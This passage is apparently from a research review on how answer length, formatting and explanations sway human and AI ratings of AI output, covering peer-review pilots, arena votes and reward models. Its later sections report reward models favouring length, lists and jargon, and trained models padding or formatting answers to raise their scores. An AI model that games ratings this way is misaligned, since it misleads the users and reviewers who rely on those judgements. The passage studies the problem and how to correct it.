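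Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, analysed 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members. On five-point scales, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors (a lead of 0.67 points), raising new points (0.61) and thoroughness (0.48). They rated the AI reviews worse on the other three, judging them more likely to overemphasise minor issues, contain technical errors and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions.

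Biswas and colleagues did not control for length or report how long the reviews were. They acknowledge that the AI reviews were longer than readers preferred, and excessive verbosity was among the five most common complaints about the pilot in the written comments. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, the same model the AAAI system used, review papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. Its reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for the human ones. When asked for a single report on papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, it averaged 1,306 words, compared with 550 for the human reports, a much smaller gap. The AAAI system used different prompts, so its reviews could have been longer or shorter than either.

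The padding trial gives a rough idea of how much of the AI reviews' lead length might explain. Padding raised coverage by 0.83 points, so length could easily account for the AI reviews' 0.48-point lead on thoroughness, a similar quality. Length is a less convincing explanation for their lead on identifying technical errors, which is about twice the effect of padding on substantiation.

Long AI reviews can also contain more substance. Fichtl and colleagues used another model to split the reviews into separate concerns, and found a median of 36 in GPT-5's reviews and 11 in the human ones. They then measured how many of the weaknesses noted by human reviewers each review also mentioned. GPT-5's reviews mentioned many more than human reviews did, but about the same number when only as many concerns were counted as a typical human reviewer raises. GPT-5's advantage therefore came from raising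 more concerns. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, limited AI reviews to five criticisms and had 45 scientists judge each criticism separately. GPT-5.2 still scored higher than the best-rated human reviewer of each paper, but its criticisms came in a structured format with quotations and commentary, which could have influenced the scores.

The AAAI survey has another confound besides length, because the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, while human reviewers could recommend rejection. In the NeurIPS study, Goldberg and colleagues found that authors gave an average of 4.65 to reviews that recommended accepting their paper and 3.24 to those that recommended rejecting it, even when other people had rated the reviews similarly. That gap is more than twice the effect of padding, and it may help explain why the AI reviews' lead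 at AAAI was larger among authors than among committee members.

Committee members gave 71% of the responses about AI reviews, while authors gave 65% of those about human reviews, so the overall comparison is also partly between committee members and authors. All respondents knew which reviews were AI-written, which could have shifted the ratings in either direction. High ratings did not necessarily mean influence, since only 13.8% of the committee members said that an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

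The same doubt about length applies, less strongly, to a trial at ICLR 2025. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) used a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to give reviewers private feedback on about 19,000 reviews. Reviewers who revised their reviews after the feedback made them 80 words longer on average. Two researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with their originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The writers of these 100 reviews had adopted most of the feedback, and the comparison did not control for length. But 80 words is far less than the nearly 500 that Goldberg and colleagues added, and the feedback was meant to make reviews more specific, so much of the preference is probably due to better reviews.

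Thakkar and colleagues cite the padding trial as a reason to consider having AI models evaluate reviews, since the models may be less biased than people. That may be too hopeful, because AI reviewers based on GPT-5.1 and Claude scored papers 0.45 points higher on average after a model rewrote them without improving their science (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*).

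Nihar Shah, one of the researchers behind the padding trial, proposed a different solution in a December 2025 tutorial, *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review*. He argued that people who rate AI reviewers reward style over substance, and that it is better to test whether the reviewers find errors planted in papers. Biswas and colleagues ran such a test, and their system found 64% of 783 errors, compared with 43% for GPT-5 with a single prompt. But nobody had established the accuracy of the reviews that their survey respondents rated.

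## How readers rate AI answers that are known to be wrong

Unlike the survey at AAAI-26, some studies of how people rate AI answers use seeded errors. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress. They asked for correct answers, answers with one minor factual error, answers with several minor errors and answers with several major ones. They also asked for factually correct answers in the style of an English learner, with either spelling or grammatical mistakes. Each of these six kinds came in a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. Wu and Aji then read all the answers and edited those in which GPT-4 had not followed the instructions.

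The major errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, which a reader would usually have to look up to catch.

Wu and Aji had 377 American crowd workers compare the answers in pairs and either choose the better one or declare a tie. Twenty people whom the researchers call experts did the same for a sample of 200 pairs, and GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 did so for the full set. The experts all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were skilled readers of English, but they were not specialists in the subjects of the answers. The researchers had chosen questions that needed no specialist knowledge.

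The results are Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Each kind of answer starts at 1,000 points and gains or loses points with every comparison. If a tie counts as half a win, an answer that is D points ahead of another is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their comparisons, which is 64% for a 100-point lead. All the answers in this table are about 100 words long except those in the second row.

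| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
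| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

People usually cite the study for its finding that judges prefer answers with factual errors to answers that are short or ungrammatical. Crowd workers did show this preference. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating among them by 121 points, while adding several major errors lowered it by only 66. These ratings imply that crowd workers would choose the long answer with major errors over the short correct one about 58% of the time. They rated the answer with major errors only 10 points above the ungrammatical one, which is practically a tie.

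Experts rated answers with major errors 137 points below short correct answers and 216 points below ungrammatical ones. At that gap, they would be expected to choose the short correct answer over one with major errors about 69% of the time. One minor error lowered an answer's rating by only 25 points, while halving its length, a cut of about 50 words, lowered it by 133. Several minor errors lowered the rating about as much as that cut did. The experts spent about two minutes on each comparison, so they had little time to look up a name.

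The experts' ratings are also much less precise than the crowd's, because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. With so few, chance could easily move a rating by 50 points. The experts' dislike of major errors is probably real, but the smaller differences could be noise.

### Rating accuracy separately

The judges voted for the answer they preferred, which need not be the more accurate one. A crowd worker might have noticed the ten cups of coffee and still found the rest of the answer more useful.

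Wu and Aji tried to correct this by asking about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately and calculating an Elo rating for each. This worked well for GPT-4, which had rated answers with several minor errors 110 points above short correct ones when it gave a single verdict, but rated them 165 points below when it judged accuracy alone. Crowd workers improved much less. Their accuracy ratings were 963 for short correct answers and 955 for short answers with several major errors. Wu and Aji say in the abstract of the final version (2025) that separate ratings brought no significant improvement for crowd workers.

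The experts' accuracy ratings were close to their overall ratings. Wu and Aji take this as a sign that the experts were already giving priority to accuracy in their overall ratings. But it could also be a halo effect, in which the experts' general impression of an answer influenced their accuracy ratings. A halo effect better explains why the experts rated the long correct answers 1180 for accuracy and the short ones 1040, even though both were free of errors. With that 140-point gap, the longer answer would win about 69% of accuracy comparisons. The crowd's gap was 93 points and GPT-4's was 42.

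That is some of the most direct evidence that length raises perceived correctness, because readers were asked about accuracy and neither version contained any errors. It is weak evidence about professionals, though. The experts were generalists, their ratings are noisy, and the longer answers had more content, which may have given readers more statements they recognised as true. Asking about accuracy separately takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but these results give little reason to expect human readers to ignore length as a result.

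### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked readers to estimate the chance that an AI answer was correct, which a choice between two answers does not reveal. The 301 participants were native English speakers in the United States, recruited online. Each rated answers to 40 questions, shown with the model's explanations. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. The researchers knew which answers were right, though these models are all long out of date.

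A model's own confidence in a multiple-choice answer is the probability it assigns to the option it chooses. Users don't normally see this probability. Steyvers and colleagues compared it with the readers' confidence in two ways.

The calibration gap concerns how closely confidence matches accuracy. In an announcement by UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers described it as "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know". To measure it, the researchers sorted the answers into bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

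ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, conf is the average confidence in the bin and acc is the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in 20 answers, of which 60% are right, and 60% confident in another 20, of which 50% are right. The errors are 0.3 and 0.1, which average to an ECE of 0.2. The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' error and the model's.

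The discrimination gap concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as measured by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A reader who is overconfident about every answer can still have a high AUC if she is more confident about the right ones.

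| Model | Share of answers correct | ECE (model / readers) | AUC (model / readers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.104 / 0.264 | 0.751 / 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.154 / 0.291 | 0.746 / 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.141 / 0.165 | 0.781 / 0.593 |

When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also considerably overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The calibration gap for the trivia questions was small.

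### Longer explanations and higher confidence

In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations' length. They gave the models no instruction about length for the long versions and told them to use as few words as possible for the short ones. The shortest versions gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The long explanations had a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, 64 for PaLM 2 and 95 for GPT-4o mini. The short ones had medians of 24 to 34 words, and the sentences without reasons had a median of 9. Each length came in three tones: sure, somewhat sure and not sure.

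Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and more confident in those with short ones than in those with none. The Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are with and without a real difference, were 25 in favor of a difference between long and short explanations and more than 100 in favor of a difference between short explanations and none. Long explanations did not improve readers' ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC for this ability was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, with a Bayes factor of about four in favor of no difference.

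Longer explanations therefore made lay readers more lenient but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers used length as a simple cue. Benk and Miller, using d′, found roughly the same pattern when they added explanations to AI advice.

The long and short explanations differed in more than length. Going from 9 words to 30 adds a reason, which readers can sensibly want. The model also wrote each version separately, so they could differ in quality. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked for a short, unsure explanation of why the answer was A, but ended it by stating that the correct answer was D. If many short explanations had errors like this, readers had good reason to trust them less. This study is a weaker test of padding than the NeurIPS trial, although it has the advantage of known right answers.

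The participants also had little chance of finding the errors. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after reading GPT-3.5's response, they got 51% right, compared with the model's 52%. Across both models, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they changed it, they did slightly worse than the model. A longer explanation cannot help someone who doesn't know enough physics to spot the error. A physicist might use the extra text to find it, but the experiment had no physicists. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic had an AUC of 0.600 for GPT-3.5's answers, compared with 0.579 for the others. That difference could be due to chance, and self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of expertise.

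The models' tone had a strong effect, which could be useful. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that says "I am not sure" when the model's own confidence is low and "I am sure" when it is high, by keeping only the responses in which tone and confidence matched. Readers' AUC rose from 0.589 to 0.694 for GPT-3.5 and by smaller amounts for the other two models, and their calibration also improved. The researchers had chosen the cut-offs for low and high confidence to give good results on the same data, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated, although most other cut-offs also helped. Wording is as easy to change as length, but it helped here because the researchers had tied it to the probability of being right. The length of an ordinary answer is not tied to that probability in the same way.

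### Whether medium-length explanations help people catch errors

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the shortest explanations were not the safest, as they would be if longer ones only made people more trusting. They recruited 24 professionals in fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare, and gave them 15 items adapted from the Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking, which employers use to assess job applicants. One item asks whether a statement about free speech depends on a particular assumption. GPT-5 had produced a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion for each item in August 2025. In seven of these responses, the researchers made the conclusion wrong and left the analysis unchanged. Participants judged whether each response was correct.

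The responses ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into short, medium and long thirds. According to their statistical model, participants recognised a wrong response as wrong 25% of the time if it was short, 54% if medium and 31% if long. They accepted correct responses 71% to 81% of the time, with little difference between lengths. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length responses may be a "sweet spot", with enough structure for people to engage with the reasoning but not enough to overwhelm them.

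The sample is too small to show that length had an effect. The 95% intervals overlap, at 13% to 42% for short responses, 36% to 71% for medium and 17% to 49% for long. The number of texts is a bigger problem than the number of people. There were only seven wrong responses, two or three in each length group. If the medium group happened to include two items in which the changed conclusion was easy to notice, the result would look the same even if length had no effect. The researchers' model allows for some items being harder than others, but it cannot separate an item's difficulty from the effect of its length, because each item came in only one length. Recruiting more participants would not fix this. Each wrong response would have to appear in all three lengths, and Friedman and colleagues propose something similar for future work.

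"Medium" is also relative, because the median response in this study had 70 words, slightly more than the median "long" explanation from PaLM 2 in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Even if there were a best length, neither study could establish what it is for a ten-page memo.

The more solid finding is that most of these professionals accepted a wrong conclusion that contradicted the reasoning directly above it, in both short and long responses. Some did notice, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". The professionals were working outside their own subjects, so their results belong between those of laypeople and those of expert reviewers.

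*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how participants responded to errors planted in chains of reasoning. Those who flagged the error reported much lower trust in the model's judgement. Participants who missed it trusted the judgement almost as much as participants trusted one based on flawless reasoning. The experiment does not establish whether the trust or the missed error came first, since people who already trusted the model may have read less carefully.

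### Arguments for and against an answer

Reasoning steps are also a kind of presentation when readers cannot check them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several forms of explanation on high-school graduates, using problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew some physics, chemistry and mathematics, but generally not enough to solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and lost 25 cents of a two-dollar bonus for each one they misjudged.

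The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's reasoning trace, the long text it produces while working on a problem. A third saw a summary of the trace in up to 250 words. A fourth saw an explanation of why the answer was correct, which another model wrote afterwards, also in up to 250 words. The last group saw a two-sided explanation, with up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong.

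Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of the answers a reader accepts that are in fact wrong.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

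False trust was lowest with two-sided explanations, but the evidence that they reduced it is weak. The 95% intervals overlap, at 32% to 50% for two-sided explanations and 38% to 57% for the answer alone. The clearest difference is between two-sided and one-sided explanations. Readers accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers with two-sided explanations and 58.0% with one-sided ones. This difference is significant in a model that allows for differences between people and between problems (p = 0.017), but a simpler comparison of the two percentages does not rule out chance.

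The definition of false trust can also mislead. Readers of one-sided explanations accepted more wrong answers than those who saw no explanation, but their false trust was lower because they also accepted many more right answers. By Palod and colleagues' own measure, traces and one-sided explanations both reduced false trust compared with no explanation, although they write in their introduction that both increased it. Traces also improved readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones about as much as two-sided explanations did, although the abstract reports an improvement only for two-sided explanations. Applying the d′ formula to the table gives 0.57 for traces, 0.54 for two-sided explanations and 0.16 for the answer alone. Readers of traces were more lenient than readers of two-sided explanations, accepting more right answers and more wrong ones.

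Two-sided explanations could still be the better choice when accepting a wrong answer would be harmful, because reviewers may then need to be less lenient. Shorter length does not appear to explain their effect, since they could be twice as long as the one-sided ones. If the extra length made readers more accepting, the arguments against the answer more than offset it. Those arguments sometimes had little substance. For one correct answer to a calculus problem, the main warning was that somebody could misapply the method or get a sign wrong. Such a warning fits almost any answer, so it may encourage caution without helping anyone find a particular mistake.

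Readers' helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to an explanation's value. They called the one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time, more than any other kind. When readers found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they did not, but they judged correctly less often (56% compared with 67%). Small AI judges can be misled in a similar way. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B accepts more answers when it sees the reasoning.

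People who know the subject may respond differently. When participants said they knew a problem's answer immediately, they judged the model's answer correctly 80% of the time with no explanation and 62% of the time with a two-sided one. But these percentages could come from groups as small as 13 judgements, and the participants were still high-school graduates, so the results can't be applied to an engineer reviewing a calculation.

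### A planned test of eloquence with experts

Deliberate errors in AI advice can mislead subject experts. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians reasoned less well about invented cases when the advice available from GPT-4o contained deliberate mistakes, even though all of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The trial compared flawed advice with sound advice, so it did not test whether the same flawed advice would have done more harm if it had been better written.

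In *Eclipsing Expertise*, presented at the information-systems conference AMCIS 2026, Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury (2026) designed an experiment to test whether experts detect an error in an AI system's analysis. Different groups of experts use a system whose explanations vary in eloquence but contain the same analysis, including one deliberate logical error. Essaied and colleagues suspect that polished language makes experts check less, particularly when it matches how people in their field expect an analysis to sound. That would fit Oppenheimer's guess that experts find their own jargon easy to read.

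The abstract lists expected contributions but no results, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere so far. The design combines constant content, a known error and expert readers, which none of the completed experiments on AI answers described above did. Its main weakness is that it tests only one error. If experts who read the eloquent version detect the error less often, that would be good evidence that eloquence can hide it, but other errors might be easier or harder to hide. And if every version contains the error, the experiment will have the same limitation as the one with the Greek teachers, who saw no correct marks.

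## Length and formatting in preference votes and reward models

Controlled experiments with expert readers are rare, but the public has cast hundreds of thousands of votes on AI answers. On websites called arenas, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the one they prefer. The sites turn these preference votes into public rankings, and AI companies train their models on similar judgements.

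These votes measure preference rather than perceived correctness, and most voters are not experts on the question. Wen and colleagues say such feedback typically comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on it. The votes still show which presentation cues are associated with approval, and training on such judgements shapes the drafts that experts later review.

### How votes become a ranking

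Most arenas use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each AI model a strength, β, and predicts the result of a vote from the difference between two strengths:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Two equally strong models each win 50% of the time, and a model that is 0.4 stronger than its opponent wins about 60%. The estimated strengths are the ones that make the actual votes most likely. Multiplying them by about 174 puts them on the same scale as the Elo ratings that Wu and Aji used.

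In this basic version, a model can gain strength either from better answers or from answers that voters find more attractive. Style control tries to separate the two by adding a term:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ × s)

Here s is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much more bold type A used, and γ is the weight voters seem to give it. Each style feature can have its own γ. The same model formats some answers more heavily than others, so γ can be estimated from whether a model wins more often than usual when its answer has the heavier formatting. The strengths then predict which model would win if both answers had the same style.

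LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to Chatbot Arena, the best-known of these sites. It controlled for length in tokens (words or parts of words), headers, bold type and lists. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers by their sum, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. When LMSYS left length out, the weights rose to 0.111 for lists and 0.056 for bold, because longer answers tend to have more of both.

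The adjustment moved some models several places in the rankings. Grok-2 mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The site later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, as LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* explains.

Style control cannot prove that voters are biased, and LMSYS did not present it as proof. Working through a reasoning problem step by step makes a model's answer longer and also more likely to be right. The regression would attribute some of that improvement to length.

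### Bold type, headers and lists in the French votes

The French government runs its own arena, Compar:IA. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes that chose a winner between two of 116 models. They measured each answer as it stood when the visitor voted and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with style terms.

The table shows how the odds of winning change when one answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other. The standard deviation here measures how much the differences between paired answers vary. The researchers estimated each feature alone and then all five together. The last column converts the joint estimates into the chance of winning an otherwise even match.

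| Feature | Odds of winning, feature alone | Odds of winning, all five together (95% interval) | Even match becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% (16.0 to 22.4) | 54.3% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% (3.0 to 12.6) | 52.2% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% (4.5 to 9.0) | 51.6% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% (1.5 to 5.4) | 50.9% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (−0.8 to 4.5) | 50.2% |

Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, 19% higher odds give the one with more bold type about 54% of the votes (1.19/2.19), a lead of about 30 Elo points.

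The estimates for headers and lists shrink by about 60% when the other features are included. An answer with many headers usually has lists and bold type as well, so an estimate for one feature alone partly reflects the others. When Zilinskas and colleagues also included length and several measures of language, the estimate fell to 11.0% for bold, 6.8% for headers and 1.7% for lists, and the last could easily be zero. Greater length went with 8.3% higher odds of winning, and a varied vocabulary with 16.8% higher odds, more than any formatting feature. Bold has the steadiest link with winning among the formatting cues, but the 11% and 19% figures don't measure what a model would gain from adding bold type to an unchanged answer.

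The link was much weaker in longer conversations. In the model with formatting alone, bold was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning the vote when visitors had asked a single question and 7.4% higher odds when they had asked more than one. This might be because visitors who continue can judge more than the look of one answer. But visitors choose whether to continue, and may do so because their questions are harder or the first answers were poor.

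The association for bold also varied by subject, at 43.9% for law and 36.0% for health, compared with 22.3% for all subjects. The evidence is too weak to conclude that people rely more on formatting when they are less able to check an answer, as laypeople seldom can in law or medicine. The subject groups were small, the researchers treated the comparison as exploratory, and the figure for science and technology, which is also hard to check, was only 20.9%.

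Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven sets of benchmark scores. Adjusting for formatting made the ranking agree slightly less well with all seven, although none of the differences was conclusive. For the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation was 0.717 before any adjustment, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after adjusting for length and language too. If formatting only misled voters, adjusting for it should have improved the agreement. The results are therefore weak evidence that good models also tend to format their answers well, in which case style control removes some real quality along with any bias.

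Whether a leaderboard uses style control can matter a great deal to a company. On the live Compar:IA site in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. They also recommend an experiment that would settle whether formatting itself affects votes, in which an arena randomly changes the formatting of otherwise identical answers.

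### From a small preference to much longer answers

Training can turn even a slight human preference for longer answers into a strong tendency to write long answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced this effect through the stages of training for each of three sets of preferences, using older Llama models with 7 billion parameters.

| Source of preferences | Longer answer preferred | Correlation between length and reward | Average length before / after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length |
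|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of answers to general questions | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 / 230 | 2% |
| Votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 / 257 | 53% |
| Conversations with automatically generated preferences | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 / 94 | 27% |

Human raters preferred the longer of two answers only 55.7% of the time. But when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, its scores correlated strongly with length. After training against that reward model, the language model wrote answers more than twice as long. The researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared scores within each group to find out how much of the higher reward came from length. For the general questions, almost none of the improvement remained within these groups.

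A tilt of less than six percentage points seems too small to produce such a strong correlation. To find the cause, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence on each pair of answers during training. Its confidence stayed low on most pairs. It rose mostly on pairs in which the longer answer had won, and when the model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. Length is much easier to learn than correctness or usefulness, so the reward model relied heavily on length.

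The researchers then replaced the learned reward with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On general questions, the resulting model beat the untrained one in 56% of comparisons, nearly the same as the 58% achieved with the real reward model. This small gap may understate the reward model's value, because the judges were AI models imitating human annotators and may have favoured length themselves. Length alone did not explain their choices, however. Picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the model trained on the formula.

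More recent reward models have the same weakness with other cues. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a data set behind many leading open reward models. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for heavy jargon was 54.4%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also had a model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They asked three people to judge each pair and compared the majority view with the choices of four reward models trained on that data set. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs that tested lists, so people evidently liked the lists too. For jargon and for vague wording, they disagreed on more than 50% of the pairs. The reward models had turned a slight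 preference for jargon in the training data into a strong one, which the people who judged the rewritten pairs mostly did not share.

### How little biased data is enough

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how much biased data it takes to make a reward model prefer a format. They first removed every answer containing that format from a preference dataset. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except for bold type or a list, always labelled the formatted one as better, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

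Without any added biased pairs, the reward model chose the version with a list 51.0% of the time, close to chance. This rose to 71.5% when biased pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% at 0.70%. For bold type, 0.14% had little effect, but 0.70% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88.0%. The base data had at most 71,600 pairs, so about 500 biased pairs at most were enough to produce these increases.

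These examples were unusual because the two answers differed only in format and the same format always won. Real preferences are messier, so a few hundred careless human choices would probably have less effect. But a company that pays professionals to grade answers should not assume that a large data set will dilute a consistent habit among a few graders.

Zhang and colleagues next used the reward models to train Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which already used bold and lists often. It used them more after training, even with the reward model that had been trained without biased pairs. Methods that repeatedly generate new answers, score them and train on the results increased formatting more than a single round of training did. Adding a list is easier than improving an argument, so if both raise the score, the model will tend to learn to add lists first.

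In the voting data that Zhang and colleagues studied, people and GPT-4 both favoured longer answers, bold type, lists and exclamation marks, but GPT-4 usually favoured them more strongly. GPT-4 also preferred emojis and links, which people did not. When Zhang and colleagues removed only the bold type from answers, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold versions 89.5% of the time. Companies that replace human judges with AI ones may therefore get more formatting than their users want.

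### How much of the preference longer answers earn

Voters who pick longer answers may mostly be choosing more complete ones. Hu and colleagues formalised this argument by splitting the quality of an answer, as a given judge sees it, into two parts:

Quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and politeness. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues estimate it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer one could not predict from the question. On this view, length has no appeal of its own, and extra words hurt an answer if they make it less desirable.

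Besides pasting an answer three times, Hu and colleagues told GPT-4 to fill its answers with broad, unrelated details while keeping the information mass about the same. GPT-4, acting as the judge, clearly preferred ordinary answers to these rambling ones. Human judges preferred detailed answers to a standard set of reference answers 61.6% of the time, and preferred concise answers to the same set only 10.8% of the time. When the researchers instead used reference answers similar in length to the answers being judged, the figures were 56.0% and 29.6%. Matching the lengths removed about half of the gap between detailed and concise answers. The remaining gap suggests that people also preferred the detailed answers for reasons other than length, although GPT-4 had written the new reference answers to a fixed word count, which may have made some of them worse.

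Two other results fit this account. In the French votes, a length advantage went with 44.6% higher odds of winning when the answers were short, but only 6.3% higher odds when they were already long. We would expect this drop if people wanted complete answers rather than length for its own sake. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the features they exaggerated went slightly against human preference on average, so filler and jargon did not easily persuade people who could compare both versions.

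Comparisons of naturally long and short answers also exaggerate the effect of length. *RATE* (2024) uses a language model to rewrite an answer at a different length, then rewrite the result back to the original length. Comparing the two rewrites cancels out much of what rewriting changes by accident. With this method, the estimated effect of length on the scores of several leading reward models was much smaller than in a simple comparison.

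The account does not easily explain why experts rated padded reviews at NeurIPS higher even though the padding added no information. One possible explanation is that each expert saw only one version. In a preference vote, padding is easy to spot because a shorter answer with the same content is beside it. A lawyer checking a memo normally has no other version to compare it with. If this explanation is right, votes understate how much padding impresses professional reviewers, but no experiment described so far has directly compared judging one version alone with judging two side by side.

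Bold type adds no information, but in the French data it was associated with 11% higher odds of an answer being preferred, after adjustment for length and language. Bold type may help readers find the main point, which would make the answer more useful but no more informative, or it may just look authoritative.

The most serious problem for correctness is that information mass counts false statements too. An invented court decision adds to the total because it is hard to predict from the question. The formula relies on the judge to deduct for the falsehood under desirability, and a judge who does not notice it will make no deduction. Hu and colleagues are probably right that much of the preference for length is a preference for information, but information that a reviewer cannot verify may raise her rating just as much as true information.

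### Corrections in training and scoring

Developers can try to remove the influence of length and format by changing the data, the reward model's training, or its scores afterwards. Changing the data is the simplest approach. Singhal and colleagues balanced their preferences so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On the Stack Exchange data, the language model's answers became shorter and the simulated annotators liked them more. On the general questions, however, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair in which an answer contained bold type or a list, which removed 57% of their data and produced a less accurate reward model.

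Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that gives separate scores for quality and format. Training penalizes the model when the quality score rises or falls with the amount of bold type or number of list items, so those patterns end up in the format score. Before this change, the reward model chose the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 89.0% of the time and the version with a list 92.5% of the time. Afterwards, the figures were 50.5% and 53.0%, and accuracy on a standard benchmark stayed about the same.

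Bharadwaj and colleagues instead trained their reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated version was labeled the worse answer. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The improvement is modest, and someone must decide in advance which features to penalize. That is difficult because the same feature can be useful in some answers, as when a nurse needs a list of dosages.

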